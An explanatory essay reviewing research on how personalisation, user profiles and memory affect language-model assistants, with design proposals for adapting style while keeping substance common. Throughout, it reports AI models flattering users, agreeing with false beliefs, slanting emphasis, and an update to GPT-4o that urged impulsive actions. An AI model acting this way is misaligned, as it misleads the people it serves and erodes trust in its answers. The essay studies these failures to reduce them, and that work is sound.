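Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when it should correct them. Agreeing with a correct claim is fine, so a fair test has to establish which claims deserve agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used 3,298 messages, each written to tempt a model into agreeing with a particular imagined user. They labelled the claims in advance as invalid, contested or unverifiable. A language model then judged whether each response had failed to challenge a claim it should have challenged.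 On a sample of 299 responses, this judge agreed with the majority of three human raters 92% of the time.

The researchers tested 14 models with different kinds of context before the message:

| Context before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Profile of the matching user | +6.97 points |
| Profile of a different user | Little change |
| Long conversation about maths, science and coding | −1.45 points |
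| Long conversation with an imagined user, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 points |
| Matching profile, then the technical conversation | +2.42 points |
| Matching profile, then a conversation with the same user | +3.53 points |

Without this context, the models agreed inappropriately roughly 22% of the time, so the matching profile increased the rate by about a third. The two controls show that neither a longer prompt nor the presence of a profile alone explains the increase. Placing 32,000 tokens of conversation between the profile and the message weakened the effect. Conversations with an imagined user raised agreement even when that user had not sent the message, so personal content seems to have some effect of its own.

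All 14 models agreed more when they had the matching profile, but the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini, so developers may be able to avoid most of the problem by choosing or training the model well. The average increase was almost the same for high-stakes claims (6.99 points) as for medium-stakes ones (6.94). The user's apparent openness to disagreement made a larger difference than the profile. Without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately 34.2% of the time with users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14.0% of the time with those who seemed open to it.

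These figures don't measure how often deployed assistants flatter people. The messages were designed to invite flattery, and each was written for the user in the matching profile. Real questions often have little to do with what an assistant remembers about the user, and for those the effect might be closer to the negligible one found with another user's profile.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations from 38 students at US colleges, who each sent the researchers' chatbot an average of 90 of their ordinary queries over two weeks. The researchers then asked five models for advice about ten everyday conflicts, adapted from posts on a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted a response as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

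| Model | Sycophantic without context | Change with the user's conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

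Adding a memory profile raised the rate at which Gemini 2.5 Pro sided with the user from 30% to about 75%. GPT 5.1 had no such increase, so a memory profile doesn't always cause one. The result for Llama 4 Scout is less reliable than the others because the researchers had to exclude 38% of its conversations after the model produced gibberish in some of them.

In Jain and colleagues' study, profiles raised agreement although the conflicts had nothing to do with the individual students. This seems at odds with the Meta study, in which an unrelated profile made little difference. One possible explanation is that Jain and colleagues gave the models an instruction to personalise along with the profiles, and they suggest this instruction may matter more than the information about the user. Consistent with this, how accurately a model could describe a student's personality had no significant effect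 on how much it agreed. Unrelated synthetic conversations also increased sycophancy by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro, whereas the Meta study found a small average decrease with technical conversations. The two studies used different models and tasks, and either could explain the difference.

Jain and colleagues had two models describe a possible government policy on each of ten topics, with and without the student's conversations, and asked the students how closely each explanation matched their views. Adding the conversations made no significant difference overall. But when the model could infer a student's views accurately, the explanations moved towards those views by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale. Some users would call this good personalisation, because the explanation starts from what they care about. Others would say it hides arguments they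 ought to hear, even if every sentence is true.

### Factual errors from a user's history

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Misleads*, studied errors of fact. They count a personalisation-induced hallucination whenever

the answer with the user's history is wrong, and the answer without it is right

This definition measures the damage the history does but leaves out any questions it helps the model answer correctly. A developer deciding whether to use the history would need to count both.

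To see whether such errors could mislead people, the researchers had small language models play students and larger ones play teachers. They chose 100 factual questions that the students could not answer unaided. Each student discussed a question with its teacher until it thought it had learned the answer, then answered by itself. Some teachers were personalised, meaning that they retrieved parts of a user's history before replying. Their students were 10.5% less accurate on average than the other teachers' students. Real students might notice a strange answer or check it elsewhere, so this is only suggestive evidence about people.

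The researchers also built PFQABench, which has 1,000 questions for 500 simulated users. Half the questions have answers that depend on the user's history, and the other half are factual questions whose answers should not depend on it. Accuracy on the factual questions fell as the researchers added more of the history to the prompt.

Their repair works on the model's internal activations, the numbers that it computes while processing a prompt. They find the layer where the user's history most affects the probability of correct answers, then train a small classifier to estimate from that layer's activations whether the history is doing harm. The hard version of the repair replaces the activations with the ones the model would have had without the history whenever the estimated risk is high. The soft version only shifts them, towards the pattern seen in correct factual answers or in correct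 personal ones. The mixed version makes the full replacement when the risk is high and uses the gentler shift otherwise. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a profile in its prompt:

| Version | Accuracy on personal questions | Accuracy on factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 47.2% | 17.2% |
| Hard | 37.6% | 80.8% |
| Soft | 48.4% | 20.8% |
| Mixed | 46.4% | 75.2% |

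Almost all the improvement on factual questions comes from removing the effect of the history, so the repair mainly decides when to return to the common model. The mixed version does this with little loss on personal questions. In the teaching experiment, it improved students' accuracy by 7.0% on average, recovering much of what they had lost.

However, the classifier's task may have been easy. It learned to separate factual questions harmed by the user's history from personal questions helped by it, and the two kinds look quite different. A question such as "Is this medicine safe for me?" needs both general facts and personal details, so removing the history could make the answer worse. The method also needs access to the model's activations, so developers who can only use a model through a company's API could not apply it.

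### Memories used where they do not belong

Personal information can also spoil an answer without making it false. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for audio to help them sleep. An assistant that recommends fast tracks is applying a correctly remembered preference to a request it doesn't suit.

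The RPEval benchmark tests whether a model can tell when to ignore a remembered preference, when to use it alongside general suggestions, and when to base the whole answer on it. When the right choice was to ignore a single preference, people chose correctly 86% of the time, compared with 38% for DeepSeek-V3, 28% for GPT-4.1, 12% for GPT-5 and 6% for the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. The prompts told the models to judge whether the preference applied. With three to eight irrelevant preferences at once, people ignored all of them 75% of the time, while no model did so more than 12% of the time.

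Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. Their results only partly support this. GPT-5 did worst when given several preferences, but the smallest model did worst when given only one. When writing full answers, the models rarely neglected a relevant preference. More often, they limited their suggestions to what the user already liked or added unnecessary personal suggestions.

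Their remedy, RP-Reasoner, works backwards from how the user phrased the request:

P(intent | query, memory) ∝ P(query | intent, memory) · P(intent | memory)

The last term represents how plausible an intent is for this user, and the one before it represents how likely someone with that intent would be to use these words. A person who wanted lively music would probably not ask for help sleeping, so the method gives that interpretation a low probability. On failures collected from a large commercial assistant, RP-Reasoner handled every preference correctly in 73% of cases, compared with 48% for an ordinary prompt. Reminding the model to consider relevance reduced the figure to 13%.

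*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) measures overuse of memory more broadly, with 1,700 test cases based on long conversations by 20 people. Some cases ask about topics unrelated to the user's memories, such as how two web protocols differ when the user mostly talks about cooking. Others test whether the model gives nearly identical answers to different questions or accepts false claims. The scores below, where higher is better, are for GPT-4o-mini without memory, with simple retrieval of past conversations, and with MemU, a more elaborate memory system.

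| Test | No memory | Simple retrieval | MemU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring unrelated memories | 99.9 | 77.6 | 38.0 |
| Ignoring memories that only seem relevant | 99.6 | 59.0 | 37.4 |
| Varying answers to different questions | 71.9 | 63.3 | 54.0 |
| Resisting false factual claims | 81.0 | 38.6 | 37.8 |
| Not always taking the user's side | 83.4 | 43.4 | 47.6 |
| Rejecting invented memories | 68.5 | 26.8 | 22.3 |

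Adding memory lowered average scores by 26.2% to 61.1% across the models and memory systems. Part of this fall is unavoidable, because a model without memory can't mention a user's hobbies, so it scores almost perfectly on the first two tests. The drop in resistance to false factual claims is more informative, because a model without memory could also have accepted them.

Both the retrieval of memories and the models' use of them seem to contribute to these problems. The memory systems returned entries even for unrelated questions, and the models gave the memories more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length. Filtering the retrieved entries would help with unrelated questions, but it would not remove memories that only seem relevant. Hu and colleagues tried five ways of checking or condensing memories before the model used them. The most effective improved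 scores by up to 20.0%, but often made the assistant worse at using memories it needed, by up to 8.5%. Methods that avoided this loss improved scores by at most 6.7%.

### Whether user-specific training has the same effects

Nearly all this evidence concerns profiles, conversations and memories in the prompt. A model with user-specific weights, or one guided by a user vector, may not make the same mistakes. A short vector for a taste for plain language contains no biographical details for the model to repeat, although it might still lead the model to give a simple answer instead of a correct one. Unlike prompting, training changes the model's weights, which can damage abilities it already had.

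To look for this damage, Dong and colleagues took a reward model that could already judge safety and reasoning and fine-tuned it separately on individual users' preferences. On two synthetic datasets where users disagreed strongly, the fine-tuned models predicted those users' choices better but became up to 20% worse at judging safety and reasoning. Models fine-tuned on real people's choices between Reddit summaries, where there was less disagreement, judged safety and reasoning about as well as before.

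These results show that user-specific training can do harm, but they don't fully separate the effects of personalisation from those of fine-tuning. Dong and colleagues measured the loss against the model before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on a narrow pooled dataset might also have made the model forget some of what it had learned. They also tested how reward models score answers, and a less accurate reward model doesn't always lead to worse answers. A better test would fine-tune assistants on individual and pooled data of the same size and kind, then compare the accuracy and safety of their answers.

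### A common model can also flatter

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, accepts that personalisation can create filter bubbles and allow psychological manipulation, but argues that universal safety limits can keep these risks manageable. A single model shared by all users needs such limits too. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model excessively flattering.

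On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

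Before its release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to go ahead. A common model may need fewer tests than a personalised one, but its developer still has to test for problems such as sycophancy.

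The episode also shows an advantage of giving everyone the same model. So many people received the update that the problem became obvious within days, and OpenAI could fix it for everyone by restoring the previous version. A fault affecting only a few kinds of user profile would harm fewer people but might go unnoticed for much longer.

The update also changed how ChatGPT used memory, so it was not a pure case of pooled training. OpenAI says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad increase. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI offered more personalisation as part of the remedy. It argued that no single default could suit 500 million weekly users and promised them more control, including a choice of personalities. This would help people who dislike flattery, but it would also let people who enjoy flattery choose more of it.

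### Personalisation and the reward for approval

The GPT-4o case suggests that some flattery attributed to personalisation may really come from rewarding approval. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when preference training makes a model more sycophantic. Suppose a user states a false belief. Let p be the share of the reference model's responses that agree with it, and let Δ be the average reward of those responses minus the average reward of responses that correct the user. If training moves the policy only slightly, then

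change in the share that agree ≈ p · (1 − p) · Δ / β

where β is again the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Agreement becomes more common if the reward model favours it, but hardly changes if the reference model almost never agrees. Stronger training can have a large effect. If 20% of responses agree and each scores higher than every correction by exactly β, training raises the share to about 40%.

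To see how often rewards favour agreement, the researchers generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each of many prompts that contained false beliefs. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. As the number of candidates grew, best-of-N sampling produced more sycophantic answers on those prompts and fewer on the rest. The reward models received no information about the user beyond the prompt, so personalisation could not have caused the effect.

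People's preference for agreement is weaker than one might expect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared preferred and rejected responses in three datasets of human choices:

| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

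Much of the preference for agreement was reasonable, because it was often strongest when the user's claim was correct. For invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the preference depended on the dataset. People in Chatbot Arena chose the more agreeable response 23.4 points more often than the less agreeable one, while people in Community Alignment chose it 2.3 points less often. So training on human feedback doesn't always lead models to flatter users, but even a modest preference for agreement could matter if training amplifies it.

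Automated judges can also reward answers for agreeing with the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write marking criteria for values such as supportiveness, and some of the criteria explicitly rewarded agreement. Those for social harmony favoured answers that avoid corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a small Llama model on criteria that emphasised each of 20 values or its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained towards the opposites. The researchers had picked values likely to increase inappropriate agreement, and training on 20 randomly chosen values increased it in some cases and reduced it in others.

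In their profile experiment, each model's weights stayed the same and only the prompt changed, so the 6.97-point increase came from the information about the user in the profile. But earlier training may have taught the models to produce answers that users approve of, with the profile only helping them to predict which answers those were. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to train models with and without rewards for approval, then test each kind with and without profiles.

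Other harms depend less on approval. An assistant that brings up cooking in an answer about web protocols isn't flattering anyone, and it could not make this mistake without a memory of the user. Using memories only for questions that need them would prevent such errors, but it would not stop a model shared by all users from flattering people if its training had rewarded flattery. To address flattery, Shapira and colleagues propose reducing the reward for responses that agree with false beliefs, by just enough to stop training from making such agreement more common. This requires detecting agreement reliably, which can be difficult when a response only implies it.

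Training an assistant on one user's ratings could cause both errors and flattery. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that preference training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because someone with a false belief may reward answers that share it. Pooled thumbs-up ratings from ordinary users have the same weakness, but with pooled training the developer can also ask other people to judge the answers. If an assistant learns only from its user's ratings, nobody else can correct the mistake. A developer could use the user's ratings for matters of taste and have independent raters check the facts.

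## Adapting style while keeping the substance common

A developer who leaves matters of taste to users and has other people check the facts can divide the assistant's answers the same way. Style adaptation adjusts the length, tone, format, vocabulary and level of explanation to the user, while keeping the facts, advice, risk information and decisions to refuse requests the same for everyone.

Suppose a doctor and a patient both ask whether someone who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, can also take ibuprofen. The assistant knows that the doctor likes technical detail. It also knows that the patient likes short, plain answers and once mentioned having had a stomach ulcer. The three designs might answer like this:

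| Design | Answer to the doctor | Answer to the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | Avoid ibuprofen unless the clinician managing the warfarin agrees, because the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding. Ask about paracetamol instead. Black stools or bleeding that won't stop need urgent care. | The same answer |
| Style adaptation | Avoid the combination unless the clinician managing the warfarin agrees. Ibuprofen impairs platelet function and can injure the gastric mucosa, which raises the risk of major haemorrhage. Ask about paracetamol instead. Melaena or persistent bleeding needs urgent care. | Don't take ibuprofen unless the person who looks after your warfarin says you can. Together they can make you bleed badly. Ask about paracetamol instead. If your poo turns black or you can't stop bleeding, get help straight away. |
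| Full personalisation | The technical answer, plus how to protect the stomach and monitor clotting if someone has to take both | Don't take ibuprofen. You've had a stomach ulcer, so serious bleeding is more likely for you. Ask about paracetamol instead. |

Full personalisation takes account of the patient's ulcer but leaves out the signs of bleeding because the patient likes short answers. Style adaptation includes those signs but misses the ulcer unless the patient mentions it in the question, in which case any of the three designs can use it. Style adaptation therefore misses only the relevant details that users leave out, but a patient may not know that an old ulcer matters.

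The style-adapted answers also contain different information, since only the doctor reads about platelets. A workable rule is that every version must include the same core claims and recommendations, and may add explanation only if it doesn't change the advice.

### Ways of enforcing the limit

The simplest method is to let users choose the style. Sampson and Bogen show that Anthropic, for example, invites users to write preferences for Claude to consider when it answers. A menu is easier for developers to control than a text box like this. Four settings with three options each give 81 combinations, few enough for a developer to try all of them on important questions. In a text box, a user can write "don't mention side effects", which looks like a request for brevity but removes information about risk. With either design, many users will never open the settings.

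Inferring style from behaviour reaches those users, but it makes it harder to ensure that only style is adapted. Sampson and Bogen describe systems that compress a user's behaviour into a string of numbers, and warn that it can be hard to tell which characteristics those numbers capture. Numbers intended to represent reading level might also reflect the user's politics.

Another method is to keep the profile away from the model that decides what to say. One model answers the question without any information about the user, and a second step rewrites the answer:

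final answer = rewrite(common answer to x, style of user u)

The profile can then affect the substance only through the rewriting. The developer can reduce that influence further by giving the rewriter a few style instructions instead of the whole profile. But a rewriter can still drop a caveat or change "usually" to "always", and it can't supply a good explanation that the common answer lacked.

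A developer who trains a separate policy for each user can instead penalise its distance from the pooled model, by maximising

average of r_u(x, y) − β · KL(π_u ‖ π_pooled)

This is the usual training objective with the pooled model as the reference. But KL divergence measures changes in the probability of text, and a small change in text can reverse its meaning. Suppose the pooled model advises against ibuprofen 90% of the time and allows it 10% of the time. A personalised policy that always allowed it, but otherwise kept the pooled model's wording, would have a divergence of only ln(1/0.1), or about 2.3. A policy that always gave the right advice in one plain wording of 200 tokens, each of which the pooled model would have chosen half the time, would have a divergence of 200 · ln 2, or about 139. A penalty weak enough to allow the plain wording would therefore hardly discourage the dangerous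 advice.

Whatever the method, a developer can test the result by asking the assistant the same question with different users' profiles, listing the claims and recommendations in each answer, and checking that the common core is always there. Because a language model's answers vary even when the profile stays the same, the developer also needs to ask each question twice with the same profile. If the core changes in 8% of those repeats and in 11% of the profile swaps, the profile accounts for about three percentage points. Detecting a difference that small reliably takes roughly 1,500 pairs of repeated answers and 1,500 pairs of swapped-profile answers.

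Swap tests also miss some failures. An assistant that gives everybody the same wrong answer would pass. An assistant that mentions a risk prominently to one user and in the last line to another might also pass, because a list of claims doesn't record order or emphasis.

### Why mistakes in style usually cost less

Advice meant for someone with different risks could harm a patient, but a doctor who gets the patient's version of the warfarin answer will only find it too simple. If the right response is worth 4 and the common one 3, the break-even formula requires the router to be right 87.5% of the time when wrong advice is worth −4, but only 50% of the time when the wrong style is worth 2.

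A router can need high accuracy even when the stakes are low. If the right style is worth only 3.2 and the wrong one 2.4, a mistake loses three times as much as a correct guess gains, so the router has to be right 75% of the time. A developer with a weak router could make things slightly worse for most users, even though no single mistake matters much.

The stronger argument for style adaptation is that users can correct the mistakes. Anyone can see that an answer is too long, whereas a patient can't see that a warning is missing. Suppose a user gets the wrong style once, asks for shorter answers, and gets the right style for the next nine questions. With the same figures, the average value is (2.4 + 9 · 3.2)/10 = 3.12, which is above the common response's 3. The developer could also start everyone on the common style and change it only on request, which needs no router.

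Adapting style in response to complaints depends on users making the effort to complain and on the system interpreting their complaints correctly. For example, a doctor who asks for plain language while drafting a leaflet doesn't want it for every later question. Users may also not notice when an explanation is oversimplified, because they may find it clear and never learn what it left out.

### Training models to be warm

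Style adaptation assumes that a developer can change how an assistant talks without changing what it tells people. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this assumption in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 3,667 responses from real conversations with ChatGPT and instructed GPT-4o to rewrite each one with more empathy, informality and validation, while preserving its exact meaning and factual accuracy. They then fine-tuned five models, ranging from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to GPT-4o, on these warmer responses.

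They compared the warm models with the originals on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions. Some versions of the questions also included a remark about the user's feelings or a false belief. These are the average increases in the error rate:

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors after warmth training |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.43 points |
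| An expression of admiration or deference towards the model | 5.24 points |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
| A false belief | 11 points |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

On medical questions without any extra remark, the warm models' error rate was 8.6 percentage points higher than the original models'. This is a substantial increase, since the original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. The abstract reports larger increases, of 10 to 30 points, but the average increase was below 10 points on each of the four tests when the message contained only the question. The warm models were also about 40% more likely than the originals to agree with users' false beliefs.

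Several controls suggest that warmth itself caused most of the damage. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for a drop in the smallest model's knowledge score, and they refused harmful requests about as often. Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the effect only from 7.43 to 6.99 points. The strongest evidence came from fine-tuning three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). Those models did about as well as the originals or better, with changes in the error rate ranging from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall.

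Some changes of style seem much safer than others. Letting users choose concise answers is probably less risky than letting them choose affectionate ones. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people often soften the truth to be kind, and that models may learn this association from human writing or from raters who reward warmth over correctness. Using bullet points isn't associated with white lies in the same way.

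The researchers spot-checked the rewritten training answers against the originals, yet models trained on them made more mistakes on new questions. This suggests that settling the content first and adding the warmth afterwards is safer than having one model do both, but that remains a guess because the experiment didn't measure the accuracy of answers produced by a separate rewriting step. Asking the original models to be warm through a system prompt, with no extra training, also reduced accuracy, although the effect was smaller and less consistent. When users stated false beliefs, performance fell by up to 14 points in one model and 12 in another.

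The warm models used the same warm style with every user, so these losses didn't come from knowing anything about the user. They would also occur in an assistant that offered warmth as an option, and would probably affect the people who most wanted it. Suppose warmth makes each answer 1 point better for a user. If training for warmth adds 7.43 errors per 100 answers, it is worthwhile only when an error does less than about 13 points of harm. For users who say they are sad, the limit is about 8 points.

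The damage could be smaller in current products. All five models date from 2024, and companies may use more elaborate training that rewards warmth and accuracy together. Messages that combine sadness, a false belief and a factual question may also be rare. But the damage could be larger in companion apps, which may train on much more emotional conversations than the ordinary ones the researchers used.

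### Omission and emphasis

The warm models sometimes fail without stating anything false. The Oxford Internet Institute's research summary, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), gives the example of the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models reject it, but a warmer model might call coughing "an interesting response" and go on to discuss it. A reader could end up believing the myth even though the model never endorsed it.

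Shortening an answer can also change its substance, even if its warmth stays the same. If a full answer makes eight points and the short version has room for three, choosing which three to keep is a decision about substance. In the gene-editing example, the plain answer says that doctors are still checking the safety of the technique, but it doesn't mention changes to the wrong part of the DNA. That answer is probably adequate for a curious reader but not for somebody considering treatment.

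Emphasis can change advice even when every fact is present. Suppose a drug causes serious side effects in 5 of every 100 people. An assistant could tell an anxious user that 95 in 100 have no serious side effects, and tell a user who likes bluntness that 5 in 100 have them. The statements are equivalent, but the first user may be more willing to take the drug. Swapping the users' profiles and comparing the claims in the answers would not reveal this difference in emphasis.

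A better test is to ask readers what they understood. The developer could show each version to its intended readers, then ask how large they think the risk is and what they would do next. If 80% of those who read the technical warfarin answer would avoid ibuprofen, but only 60% of those who read the plain one would, the two versions don't give the same advice in practice.

A single answer for everyone can also fail this test. If patients don't know what melaena is, the same technical answer gives them less information about risk than it gives doctors. Giving both groups the same substance may require different vocabulary.

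For contested questions, a developer can at least forbid the model to use emphasis to push a view. OpenAI did this in the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* explains that OpenAI also counted refusing to discuss a topic as a form of agenda. Such a rule is easier to apply to a model's own agenda than to a user's preferences, because any short answer has to leave something out and the user may have asked for the slant.

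### What users lose when only the style adapts

Adapting style helps little when users disagree about what an answer should contain. Some of the grieving users described earlier, for example, want an answer that draws on their faith, while others want a secular one. Suppose each user values the kind of answer they want at 4 and a carefully neutral one at 2. If adapting the neutral answer's tone raises its value by 0.5, that closes only a quarter of the gap.

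In *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment of Large Language Models*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) count respect for users' values among the main benefits of personalisation. They cite WebGPT, an early OpenAI system that favoured Western and US-centred reference points when asked what a wedding looks like. Describing the same wedding in simpler words or a friendlier tone wouldn't help a user from another culture. Giving everyone the same substance doesn't make it neutral either, since, as Kirk and colleagues point out, developers have often based it on feedback from fewer than 100 people.

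However, guessing someone's values is riskier than guessing their preferred length. If a secular mourner values a religious message at −4, and the style-adapted neutral message is worth 2.5, the assistant has to guess correctly about 81% of the time for tailoring the content to be worthwhile. It can avoid guessing by asking whether the user would like something that draws on their faith. A common model can also give religious consolation to anyone who requests it. Those who lose out are then mainly people who don't think to ask, or who don't want to answer questions while grieving.

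Keeping the substance common also loses little where users want the same things explained differently. The case for doing so is therefore strongest for questions of fact and safety, and weakest for questions such as how to mourn or what to celebrate, which may have no correct answer.

### Who decides what users can change

Kirk and colleagues propose limits at three levels, with no choice at a lower level able to override a limit set above it. The first is the law, which forbids some kinds of output, such as child abuse material and incitement to genocide, so no user should be able to personalise a model to produce them. Each developer then sets its own limits on behaviour that is legal but harmful or contested. One company might allow a model to adopt far-left or far-right values, while another might permit only centrist positions. Users are free to choose whatever remains, including the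 reading level and style of the answers and what the assistant remembers.

If a developer sets a tight middle limit, the result is style adaptation. The proposal doesn't require this, and a developer could let users personalise values too. The proposal is also less useful for factual accuracy. A misleading answer about coughing and heart attacks is usually legal, so the company would decide whether an assistant may adapt it to the user's beliefs. Kirk and colleagues present the scheme as a way to allocate these decisions and accept that the decisions themselves are contentious.

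OpenAI's current rules have a similar structure. The company revised its Model Spec in October 2026 (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their own applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection (Constantin, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, 2026). Users can override some defaults only explicitly, while weaker ones, called guidelines, can give way to what the context implies (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026).

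OpenAI also removed most of its detailed style instructions so that style can follow users' preferences more closely. As part of the same change, it cut back the earlier version's sections telling the model to love humanity and be curious. Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity was never a matter of style.

The new rules allow more than style adaptation, because the model may use memories and past conversations to work out what a user wants. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German report on the changes, sets out several restrictions on this:

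- The model should not use information merely because it is available.
- It should not treat a request made in one situation as a lasting preference.
- Preferences that it infers must never override explicit instructions of equal or higher authority.
- If a user asks how it used their information, it should answer fully and accurately.

Users should also never have to wonder whether they would have received a better answer without personalisation. A developer could test for this difference by running the profile-swap test with an empty profile and having independent raters compare the answers. This is worth testing because OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

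The Spec is firmer on flattery. Constantin reports that the model must not choose an answer because it expects the user to like it. The model may argue for one side when a user asks, but must otherwise be objective. So a user could ask for the best case for one policy, but the assistant shouldn't present only that case just because it has guessed how the user votes.

Anthropic's equivalent of OpenAI's Spec is Claude's constitution, which, in Mowshowitz's comparison, relies more on character and virtue and less on rules of action. The version that Anthropic published in January 2026 gave examples of defaults that users could change. They could ask Claude to use crude language, give blunt feedback, or stop suggesting professional help when they discussed personal struggles, provided nothing indicated that they were at risk. Suggesting professional help is advice rather than style, so Anthropic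 too let users change some of the substance when they explicitly asked.

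## Weighing the conditions together

Rules like these decide what an assistant is allowed to adapt. The developer still has to work out whether adapting it would help, and one rough way to do so is to put the conditions into a single formula:

gain = s · [p · r + (1 − p) · w − c] + (1 − s) · d − k

Here s is the share of prompts on which the developer has observed the user's type (the prompts with overlap), and p is how often the system identifies the right type on those prompts. The right response is worth r, the wrong one w, and the best common response c. On the remaining prompts, d is the average gain or loss compared with the common response. The last term, k, is the robustness loss, which is the average value lost to the factual errors, flattery and misplaced memories that personalisation adds.

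The formula is only an illustration. It uses one average for each quantity, counts every user equally, and leaves out the cost of building the system.

### A worked example

Suppose r = 4, w = 0 and c = 3, as in the earlier summary example, routing is right 90% of the time, and 60% of prompts have overlap. On those prompts, users receive an average of 3.6 instead of 3, which adds 0.6 · 0.6 = 0.36 to the gain.

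The result then depends on the other 40% of prompts. If the system keeps personalising on those and picks the right response only 55% of the time, about the accuracy that reward models reached without overlap, users receive 2.2 on average and d is −0.8. If it gives the common response instead, d is zero.

| Prompts without overlap | d | Gain before k | Gain with k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised anyway | −0.8 | 0.04 | −0.06 |
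| Given the common response | 0 | 0.36 | 0.26 |

A robustness loss of 0.1 makes the first design worse than the common model but leaves the second clearly better. The second design would probably also have a smaller k, because it uses the profile less often.

### Why strength in one condition may not help another

Improving one quantity can make up for some shortfalls in another. If routing in the second design became perfect, the gain after k would rise from 0.26 to 0.5, enough to offset a much larger robustness loss. But several of the quantities are multiplied together, so improving one may achieve nothing while another is too low.

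If everyone's favourite response is the common one, r equals c, so perfect routing gains nothing and every mistake is a loss. If routing accuracy is 70%, below the break-even point of 75%, more overlap increases the loss. With the common response as the fallback, the gain before k falls from −0.12 to −0.2 as overlap rises from 60% to 100%, because the system makes the same poor guesses on more prompts.

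Good routing can't fully compensate for missing overlap either. Even with perfect routing wherever there was overlap, the first design would need overlap on more than half of all prompts to come out ahead when k = 0.1.

The value r must also reflect the answers the system actually writes. Suppose the reward model predicts users' preferences perfectly, but the policy achieves only a fifth of the possible improvement, so r is 3.2. If mistakes are as bad as before, the second design loses 0.07 before k is counted, even with 90% accuracy.

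### Rare harm behind an average

A robustness loss of 0.1 could mean that every answer is slightly worse, or that one answer in 10,000 does 1,000 points of harm and the rest are unaffected. In the second case, a developer who checked 1,000 answers would have a 90% chance of seeing no harmful ones, and might conclude that k was zero. To be 95% confident that harmful answers are rarer than one in 10,000, the developer would need to check about 30,000 and find none.

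Toner writes in *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook* that chatbots have driven some users to psychosis, divorce and suicide, and that simple personalisation features contributed in some cases. A formula that adds all benefits and harms together allows a suicide to be offset by giving a million other people summaries of a better length, which is unacceptable. A developer should therefore set a separate limit on severe harm and apply the formula only to designs that meet it.

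### Summaries, consolation and medication

The quantities differ a good deal between requests, so a single assistant may need to personalise some answers and not others.

| | Summary length | Consolation after a death | Medication advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit of the right response | Moderate | Large | Small for the facts, larger for the explanation |
| Cost of the wrong one | Ends when the user asks for another length | Large, at a bad moment | Possibly severe and hard to notice |
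| Routing | Easy from past choices or a setting | Poor by inference, good if the user says | Depends on medical facts more than tastes |
| Overlap | High | Low | Low for lay users |
| Robustness loss | Small | Flattery and emotional dependence | Rare but serious errors |

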